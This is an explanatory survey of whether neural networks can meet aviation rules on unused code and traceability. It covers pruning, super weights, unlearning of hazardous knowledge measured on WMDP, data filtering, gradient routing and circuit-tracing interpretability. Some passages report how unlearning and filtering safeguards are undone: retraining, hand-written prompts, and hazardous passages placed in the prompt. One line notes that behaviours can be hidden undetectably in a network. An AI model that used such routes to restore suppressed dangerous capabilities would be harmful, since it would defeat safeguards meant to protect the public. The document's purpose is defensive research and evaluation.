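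These neurons are the closest thing to dead code in a large network, because they seem to result from a flaw in the training method. Almost all of the dead neurons in Rnj-1 were the same ones on ordinary web text, mathematics and program code, so they are less likely to serve a specialised subject. But Dewulf and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Their criteria for a dead neuron allow small, non-zero values, and in a finished model it is hard to tell a dead neuron from one that learned a stable feature and stopped changing.

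A neuron that is inactive most of the time, unlike one that never activates, may still be needed. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses a variant of ReLU, about 93% of the neuron values it measured are zero on average. A developer could not delete 93% of the neurons, because different inputs activate different ones. In the |x1 − x2| network, each of the two hidden units is zero for at least half of the inputs, but the network needs both.

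### Pruning

Pruning doesn't require a weight to be unused, only that the network performs acceptably without it. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Give each weight a score. The usual one is its magnitude, the size of the number without its sign.
2. Rank the weights and choose how many to remove, for example the lowest-scoring 30%.
3. Set those weights to zero.
4. If necessary, train the remaining weights further to recover lost accuracy.
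5. Measure the network on a test set, and either accept the result or remove fewer weights.

Magnitude is easy to compute but can be misleading. In the |x1 − x2| network, a developer could divide the second hidden unit's incoming weights by 1,000 and multiply its outgoing weight by 1,000. The output would stay the same for every input, because 1,000 × max(0, 0.001·(x2 − x1)) equals max(0, x2 − x1). But the two incoming weights would be the smallest in the network, so pruning by magnitude would remove them first.

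Some methods score whole neurons by how strongly they respond to data. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) averages each neuron's absolute value over the tokens in a prompt, a compromise that saves memory. The average can hide an occasional strong response. A neuron with a value of 50 on one token in a thousand, and zero on the rest, gets the same score as one that is always at 0.05.

Despite these weaknesses, developers can often remove a large share of a network. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jaiswal and colleagues, who removed 30–50% of the weights from pretrained language models without retraining. Performance collapsed quickly once removal passed a certain threshold. The result suggests that these models are highly redundant, but not that the removed weights had no function.

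### The loss from deleting a single weight

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting one weight can do far more damage than deleting thousands of others. In Llama-7B, they compared setting a single weight to zero with keeping that weight and removing the 7,000 largest of the rest. The table includes perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

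| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| One weight removed | 35.14% | 1,211 |

Without that one weight, the model wrote gibberish. The weight is in an early layer, where it multiplies a large value and produces an enormous one. Connections that skip layers carry this value through the rest of the network, where it helps suppress common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. After the deletion, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

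Yu and colleagues found between one and six of these "super weights" in each model they list. These weights are large but not always the largest, so magnitude alone does not identify them. The team instead ran one prompt through the model and looked for spikes in the values entering and leaving certain layers.

Subramanian and colleagues deleted super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed in five models, and all five collapsed. They then removed the two largest weights in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. This confirms that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The other five models may still have super weights, because the team did not use the spike-based search on them.

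Larger parts of a network can differ just as much in importance. Some models divide certain layers into blocks, called "experts", and run only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are crucial to the model.

Deleting one character can also break an ordinary program, but an engineer can usually see from the program text what a line does before deleting it. Engineers can't tell what effect a super weight has from its value alone, so they have to run the model to find out.

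### Losses that an average can hide

Developers usually judge pruning by average scores, which barely reflect rare cases. Suppose 1% of the tests for the |x1 − x2| network have x2 larger than x1. Deleting the second hidden unit reduces the score from 100% to 99%, which many developers would accept for a smaller network, but the network now gets every input where x2 is larger wrong.

Pruning based on average performance tends to harm performance on rare inputs first, because a weight that helps slightly with common inputs contributes more to the average than one that is essential for one input in 100,000. In a safety-critical system, that rare input may be the emergency the system exists to handle.

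Published results show that accuracy can fall much more on some tests than on others, although they don't compare common inputs with rare ones. When Yu and colleagues removed 7,000 weights from Llama-7B, average accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. It fell by 0.2 points on a set of science questions, but by 3.6 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Singh and Sajjad found a similar pattern with quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. Accuracy usually dropped by 1–4%, but for one version of Phi-2 it dropped by 17% on judging whether film reviews were positive.

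The choice of test matters too, because a developer who uses only a multiple-choice test can badly underestimate the damage from a deletion. Deleting two weights from OLMo-7B increased its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Subramanian and colleagues explain that a model can still pick the best of four fixed answers after losing much of its ability to write text.

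### Several features in one neuron

Deleting a neuron is particularly risky if it serves several purposes. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. Researchers call this superposition. The table shows how a hypothetical network could represent six subjects with four neurons.

| Subject of the text | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
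| Law | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Music | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sailing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The next layer detects law by computing max(0, N1 + N2 − 1), which is 1 for a legal text and 0 for a text about any of the other five subjects. Each subject has a similar formula. This works as long as each text is about only one subject. A text about both law and sailing activates all four neurons, so the network detects all six subjects.

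No neuron in this example represents only one subject. If developers delete N1, the network can no longer detect law, medicine or chess. But if their tests contain only texts about cooking, music and sailing, N1 is always zero, so it looks unused and deleting it does not lower the test scores. Superposition also makes it hard to remove a single unwanted capability by deleting neurons.

Some evidence of such sharing comes from real language models. Voita and colleagues suggest that the later layers of OPT have few inactive neurons because those layers handle too many fine-grained concepts for each to have its own neuron. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, who identified groups of neurons that store particular kinds of facts. Some neurons were used for more than one kind of fact, and switching off the group for one kind could affect the others.

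### How pruning differs from removing dead code

Developers who remove dead code expect the program to behave exactly as before, whereas those who prune a network accept that its behaviour will change and check that the change is small on their tests. If they then retrain the remaining weights, they produce a different network, and evidence about the original does not automatically apply to it.

In some cases, developers can prove that a neuron is dead, meaning that it always outputs zero. Suppose that a network's inputs always lie between 0 and 1, and one unit computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 3). The sum x1 + x2 − 3 can never exceed −1, so the unit always outputs zero and developers can delete it without changing the network's output. This proof relies on the permitted range of inputs rather than on a set of tests. It is much harder to construct for later layers, where the range of possible inputs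 depends on all the earlier layers, and it doesn't carry over directly to functions such as SiLU that rarely give an exact zero.

A part that provably has no effect may still be needed. In the faulty |x1 − x2| network, the second output weight is 0, so developers could delete the second hidden unit without changing any output. But they should repair the network instead, because the requirement calls for a function that this unit should have provided. To recognise this, they need to know what the unit is for, which is information that traceability provides for ordinary code.

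Pruning is useful because a smaller network needs less memory and can run faster, but it does little to meet the purpose of the rule on unused code, which is to ensure that all code can be traced to a requirement. If developers removed half of GPT-3's 175 billion weights with no loss on any test, they still could not trace the remaining 87.5 billion to a requirement.

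## Can an unwanted capability be removed from a trained model?

Deleting weights that seem unused does not stop a network from doing things nobody asked for, but developers can instead try to remove a specific unwanted capability, such as answering questions about biological weapons. The best results so far come from controlling what a model learns or where it stores that knowledge. Methods that only adjust a finished model mostly suppress the capability, and further training can bring it back.

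These methods all require developers to first name the capability and collect text about it. Analysis of unused code doesn't require developers to know what they are looking for, because a coverage tool will report even a branch that everyone has forgotten.

The |x1 − x2| network shows how suppression differs from removal. Suppose a developer wants the network to return 0 when x2 is larger than x1. They could set the second output weight to 0, or delete the second hidden unit with all its weights. The two networks would give the same output for every input, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them. But in the first network, the hidden unit still computes x2 − x1, and further training needs to change only one number to restore the response. In the second, training would have to build a new unit. The difference is easy to see by reading the weights of a network with only six, but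 nobody can do this for a language model.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a specific piece of knowledge or capability. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures this with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material rather than the material itself, to avoid helping attackers. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A good unlearning method brings a model close to that score without lowering its results on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects.

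Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method. It uses one collection of text about the unwanted subject and another of ordinary text, and it works on the values that one layer of the model produces. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖*h*′(*x*_f) − (*h*(*x*_f) + *c*·*u*)‖² + α‖*h*′(*x*_r) − *h*(*x*_r)‖²,

where *x*_f is hazardous text, *x*_r is ordinary text, and *h* and *h*′ are the layer's values in the original and the changed model. The first term pushes the values for hazardous text a distance *c* in the direction *u*, which disrupts the later layers. The second keeps the values for ordinary text where they were, and α sets the balance between the two.

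In this version, *u* points from the model's values for "You are an expert at" a subject to its values for "You are a novice at" the same subject. Later papers credit the same work with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a variant that uses a random direction, and use it as a standard baseline.

Li and colleagues tried their method on two models, with 7 billion and 34 billion weights.

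| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The MMLU averages understate the loss in some subjects. Zephyr-7B kept most of its score on college biology and computer science, but its scores on virology and computer security fell sharply. Those parts of MMLU test introductory knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

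The team then tried to recover the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers from the model's internal values, but these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out the answers to two questions. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Li and colleagues took the probe results as evidence that the method does more than hide the information, but they acknowledged that it does not stop someone who has the weights from training the knowledge back in.

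### Has the information left the weights?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter standard. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, a model that had completely lost this fact would have the same weights as it does now, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, removal requires

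*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *Y* is the answer, θ is the original weights, *U* is the unlearning method, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of historical events, and split them into five groups of 157.
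2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
3. Retrain the model on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth.

If unlearning had removed the fifth group of facts from the weights, retraining on the other four groups would not restore it. Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For facts from the model's original training, retraining brought accuracy on the fifth group back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining, so the methods had hidden most of the information without removing it.

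Retraining could have taught the model something about the fifth group, so Deeb and Roger tested for this with invented people and birthdays. A model not previously trained on these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the fifth group after retraining on the other four, not far above guessing.

Testing unlearning on facts that researchers have just added to a model can make a method look effective even if it fails on knowledge from the model's original training. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods held up much better, with recovery below 35%.

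### Copying the outputs into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) show why changing a model's outputs isn't enough to remove a capability. They trained one network of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they trained both on Korean afterward, the formerly bilingual network learned it much faster. Like the |x1 − x2| network with an output weight of 0, it had behaved as if the capability were absent while its weights still held most of what the capability required.

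A network that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs did not have this advantage, and learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and many developers already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest unlearning first and distilling afterwards, so that the new network learns the suppressed model's behaviour without inheriting its weights.

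Distilling into a completely new network costs a lot of computation, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. They replace its weights with

(1 − α)·θ + α·β·*N*,

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, *N* is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing of the old model left). They then distil the suppressed model into the damaged copy. More damage makes relearning slower but costs more to repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. These results came from small networks that had to lose Korean, or multiplication and division.

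Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, to remove the WMDP knowledge. The model again relearned the knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by about 4.9% on average. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team suspects that it used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015% as much as Google used to train it.

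### Leaving the subject out of the training data

A more direct approach is to prevent a model from learning the unwanted material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dangerous biology. Their filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which is more than 90% of them.
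2. A small language model reads the rest and estimates whether each is about the unwanted subject. The filter discards those that score above a threshold.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried discarding every document that failed the first stage, which removed about 8% of the main training data.

The team tested the filtered models on WMDP's biology questions, after correcting a flaw that let a model score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer. In one corrected version, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

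The filtered models also resisted retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, over 10,000 steps, the filtered models resisted more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal values when it processes hazardous material.

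But a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models performed well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining together with a passage in the prompt. A language model can apply instructions that appear only in its input, so leaving a subject out of its training gives a weaker guarantee than leaving a function out of an ordinary program.

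Filtering also requires developers to train the model from scratch, and the filter makes mistakes. The models in this experiment were fairly weak, because the team trained them only until the unfiltered version reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

### Storing the capability where developers can delete it

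Developers can try to avoid the problem of shared neurons by deciding in advance where the network will store the unwanted subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this. During training, the program calculates how to change each weight in response to each example. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes so that chosen examples affect only chosen parts of the network.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version called selective gradient masking. They set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and divide the training text into three groups:

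- Text that is clearly about the unwanted subject changes only the weights in the reserved part.
- Text that is clearly about something else passes through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the other weights learn to work without it.
- Text that nobody has classified with confidence trains the whole network as usual.

After training, developers set the reserved weights to zero.

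Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and treated biology as the unwanted subject. The part reserved for biology was one of the 32 attention heads (units that combine information from different words) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block of layers. They measured removal by how badly the model predicted biology text. It did worse on that text than models trained on filtered data that performed equally well on general text. Reaching the same general performance as a normal model took about 5 or 6% more computation.

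The team then retrained several versions on a mixture of biology and other text and counted how many steps each needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

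The main advantage over filtering is that some mislabelled text does little harm. In a second experiment, on a bilingual English and Spanish model, the team left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the rest of the network had learned only as much Spanish from these 144 million unlabelled tokens as it would normally learn from 965,000, or 0.7% of the total. Once training on the labelled text has concentrated Spanish in the reserved part, the unlabelled text mostly changes the weights there too. Leakage into the rest of the network decreased as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Even the largest of these models is tiny, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes, and Shilov and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

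Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to models that somebody has already trained. Their method, REX, is for models that contain experts, and it has four steps:

1. Find the experts that the model uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. Add copies of them, and weaken the originals.
2. Train the model further, so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the original ones.
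3. At the same time, train the router, which chooses the experts for each token, to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep other text away from them.
4. Delete the new experts, then apply a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. Jin and colleagues then compared REX with other methods after standard fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. Fine-tuning raised the biology score from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU, close to the original model's 83.2%, and from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX.

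These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that REX would stop a determined attacker. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, developers do the fine-tuning with the new experts still attached, then delete them. An attacker who downloads the public version and trains it on hazardous text would face a different task. REX also doesn't fully separate the hazardous knowledge. Some of it stays in the original experts and in parts of the model that REX never retrains, which is why step 4 is necessary.

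### The largest models so far

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 35 billion weights, is the largest of the models in these studies whose names give their size. Kimi K2 has nearly 30 times as many. The evidence for filtering comes from models with 6.9 billion weights, and the evidence for selective gradient masking comes from models with at most 254 million.

Some developers of leading models have probably applied filtering on a much larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues list several who had mentioned it publicly by 2025, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed or how they evaluated the result, so an outside evaluator cannot use these public mentions as evidence that a capability is absent.

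### Why a failed test proves little

Once developers delete a branch from an ordinary program, no input can execute it, and they can confirm this by reading the code. With a network, they usually have to infer that a capability is absent from failed attempts to elicit it. Those attempts may have failed only because the developers used the wrong prompt, the wrong retraining data or too few training steps.

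After a model was unlearned with RMU, linear probes found almost nothing and the model withstood many automated attacks, but Deeb and Roger cite a study in which people obtained hazardous information from it with hand-written prompts. Their own retraining test then recovered most of what the model was supposed to have lost. The failure of the probes and automated attacks therefore did not show that the knowledge was gone. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, points out that methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that held-out questions are enough to reveal any remaining knowledge.

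Better tests reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it. Deeb and Roger warn that a method could pass their test by hiding each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering some facts might not help recover the others. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can hide a behaviour in a network so well that no efficient inspection will find it.

The errors can also go the other way. A high multiple-choice score may come from tricks such as choosing the longest answer, and a model that relearns a subject slowly may be worse at learning in general. The most reliable comparison is with a model that never saw the material, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, but training such a model at the size of Kimi K2 would be extremely expensive.

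### Could a suppressed capability count as deactivated code?

Aviation developers may keep deactivated code if it serves a requirement in another configuration, complies with the standard, and is switched off by a mechanism they have assured. A suppressed capability could meet the first condition, but the other two would be difficult to meet.

Developers could write a requirement that another version of the model have the capability. Li and colleagues suggest giving virologists and security professionals access to the original model, and everyone else access to the version that has undergone unlearning. Selective gradient masking and REX also produce a full version and a restricted one. But a language model picks up many capabilities that nobody planned for any version, and those would count as extraneous.

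Complying with the standard is harder, because nobody can trace a model's knowledge of virology to low-level requirements when that knowledge is spread across billions of weights. Suppressing the knowledge doesn't make it easier to trace.

With unlearning in particular, the mechanism that switches the capability off is hard to inspect. In the landing-gear program, an engineer could read the line that checks `test_mode` and see what would turn the branch on. RMU instead changes the model's weights in ways that people cannot interpret, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes. A separate component that blocks unwanted outputs would at least give an evaluator something to examine.

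Whether a model meets NASA's looser rule, which lets code stay if it can't run by accident, depends on how people use the model. An aircraft system with frozen weights doesn't train in flight, so relearning is a risk only when developers update it. Even a seemingly harmless update could restore the capability, since ordinary fine-tuning undid most of RMU's effect on Qwen3.5. If a language model's weights are published, anyone can deliberately retrain them to restore the capability. Freezing the weights also doesn't stop an unusual prompt from bringing out the suppressed behaviour.

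Deleting the weights that hold a capability is closer to DO-178C's exception for extraneous code that stays in the source but not in the executable program. With REX, a check of the public file can prove that the added experts are gone, but not that the capability is, because the remaining weights may still hold part of it.

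## Can a requirement be traced to particular weights?

Developers can't yet trace a requirement to particular weights in a large model. In small models, researchers have traced simple behaviours, such as closing a quotation mark, to a handful of weights. They are much further from linking each weight back to the requirement it serves. In an ordinary model with 70 million weights, an automated search found a reliable description for only 0.4% of the weights it sampled.

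### What a trace would have to show

Developers would have to list the weights that implement each requirement and name the requirement that each weight serves. They can do both for the |x1 − x2| network because its requirement splits into two cases that match its two hidden units.

| Weights | What they compute | Part of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 into the first hidden unit, 1 out of it | x1 − x2, if positive | Distance when x1 is larger |
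| −1 and 1 into the second hidden unit, 1 out of it | x2 − x1, if positive | Distance when x2 is larger |

Such a table would be hard to make for a language model mainly because a weight has an effect only in combination with the weights before and after it, and because of superposition it can contribute to several unrelated subjects. The table's length is a smaller problem. At one weight a second, one reviewer would need about 222 years to get through 7 billion weights, but a thousand reviewers could finish in under three months, and a computer would be faster still.

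The weights also have no low-level requirements to trace to, because in training nobody splits the function into smaller ones. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, likewise says that the usual steps of deriving detailed requirements and tracing them into the implementation are missing for the AI component.

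Researchers therefore work backwards from a finished network, trying to describe what its parts do. Engineers would then have to match that description to the requirements.

### Finding circuits by switching parts off

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. The usual way to find one is ablation, which means switching parts off and watching what happens:

1. Choose a behaviour and write prompts that elicit it.
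2. Describe the network as a graph. The nodes are parts such as neurons or attention heads, and the edges are the connections between them.
3. Switch off some nodes or edges, by setting their values to zero or to their average on ordinary text, and measure how much the answers change.
4. Continue until only the parts that the behaviour needs are left.
5. Check that the remaining circuit produces the behaviour by itself, and that the network loses the behaviour without it.

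Step 4 is difficult because there are so many combinations to try. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on slow searches or inaccurate approximations. They instead treat the choice of edges as an optimisation problem.

In the |x1 − x2| network, only the first hidden unit affects the output on prompts where x1 is larger. The circuit for those prompts is therefore that unit and its three weights, which matches the trace table.

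In language models, the results are much less precise. In 2022, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights. It covers sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads with nearly 200,000 weights each, so the trace leads to about 5 million weights.

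Finer circuits in ordinary models tend to be too large to interpret directly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) mentions one earlier attempt with this problem and another whose circuits needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic tried to get around this by replacing neurons with units that are easier to interpret. They described the method in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025:

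1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's layers of neurons. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given input and often respond to a recognisable concept.
2. Put the transcoder in place of those layers. The result is a replacement model.
3. Run one prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature affects the other features and the output. Anything that the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which have no interpretation.
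4. Draw the most influential features and their connections as a graph, called an attribution graph.
5. Change the value of a feature and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Other researchers can now do steps 3 to 5 on open models with PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, a free software package.

Anthropic's team used the method to study simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model. The best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, according to a summary in Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*. In companion work on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao and colleagues add that the method doesn't fully explain why an attention head attends to one word rather than another.

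The main limitation for traceability is that the graph describes the replacement model. It can link a behaviour to features, but those features are built from the transcoder's weights, and the aircraft or chatbot would run on the model's original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this mismatch makes it hard to edit a model's weights predictably or to tell how the model will behave on a different kind of input.

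The replacement can also reach the right answer through different steps. Suppose a model gets from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to its capital, Austin. A transcoder might learn to go straight from Dallas to Austin. An engineer who relied on its graph would not know that the model uses Texas. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of error in a small logical model whose true workings were known. The transcoder turned circuits with several steps into sums of single steps.

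A graph also covers only one prompt, but a trace has to hold for every input. Gao and colleagues report that the connections between features become noisy when researchers calculate them for all prompts at once.

Arora, Wu and colleagues suggest in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the replacement may not always be necessary. They found that a model's own neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, another tool for extracting features, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. Each neuron has its own incoming and outgoing weights, so such a trace would at least lead to weights in the real network.

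### Models trained with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to be easier to read from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other node fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When they instead switched off only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

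An edge in these circuits is a single non-zero weight, so this method comes closest to the trace that a certification standard would ask for. The team explained three circuits by hand, which took about a day of a researcher's time for each. The simplest one decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark:

- One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark.
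- Another neuron there is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A requirement such as "Close each string with the mark that opened it" would therefore trace to 9 weights, at least for the prompts in this task.

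Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on a long nested list, because the extra text would dilute the average. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The team also made the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These predictions are good evidence for the explanation, because the team derived them from the circuit and then confirmed them on the complete model.

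Tracing weights back to a requirement works less well, even in these circuits. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. The other 32 may serve other functions, but the circuit doesn't show what those are. The explanation of the bracket circuit covers six channels (individual values that the layers pass along) with 283 edges, and leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. Many nodes in the more complicated circuits still serve several functions.

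These models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues say that these models are unlikely ever to match the leading models, and that it is still hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

The team therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. When the team changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was smaller in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The team calls these results preliminary.

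### Circuits that work for the wrong reason

A small circuit can give the right answers without being the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as expected, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then ran the same search on a nonsense task. After a sentence beginning with a man's name, the correct next word was "is", and after a woman's name it was "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

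In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The right pronoun depends on the first name. But the two people were of opposite sexes in every sentence Drori used for the search, so a circuit could also use a shortcut and choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. He ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target performance. Many of these found only the shortcut, which gives the wrong pronoun whenever both people are of the same sex. The full model gave the right pronoun for 81% of such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut alone.

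A developer who based a trace on one of these circuits would list the wrong weights, and the tests used to find the circuit would not reveal the mistake. Drori points out that his results are evidence against the search method, not against training sparse models. He also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to average values, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits.

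A researcher in parameter decomposition, commenting on Drori's post, suggested a way the search can go wrong. Suppose one node adds 5 to an answer and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the answer unchanged, so the search discards them even though the model uses both. In a large graph, a search can find many combinations that happen to cancel like this. The researcher proposed removing random or deliberately damaging selections of the supposedly unneeded parts. If the answer stays the same under the most damaging selection anyone can find, those parts are more likely to be unnecessary.

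### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition uses this stricter test. It splits the network's weights into parts, rather than looking for parts among the existing neurons or attention heads. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the idea on three toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the original version required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, and presents a version that requires less compute. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended that version to small transformers, the kind of network used in language models.

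The method writes each table of weights *W* as a sum of simpler tables:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers. In the table *uv*ᵀ, each row is *v* multiplied by the corresponding number in *u*. Bushnaq and colleagues call these tables subcomponents.

The hidden weights of the |x1 − x2| network form a table with two rows, which one can write as [1, −1; −1, 1]. There are many ways to split it. Here are two:

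- By rows: [1, −1; 0, 0] + [0, 0; −1, 1]
- By columns: [1, 0; −1, 0] + [0, −1; 0, 1]

In both splits, the pieces add up to the original matrix. Any input needs at most one of the two pieces in the row split, but nearly every input needs both pieces in the column split. For example, if x1 is larger, developers can remove some or all of the second piece of the row split without affecting the output, because the second hidden unit stays at zero. The row split therefore better describes what the network does, and it matches the trace table.

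Training looks for a split like this automatically. The pieces should add up to the original weights, each piece should be simple, and each input should need as few pieces as possible. The newest version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), also searches for the partial removal of unneeded pieces that would damage the output most, and adjusts the split until the output withstands that removal.

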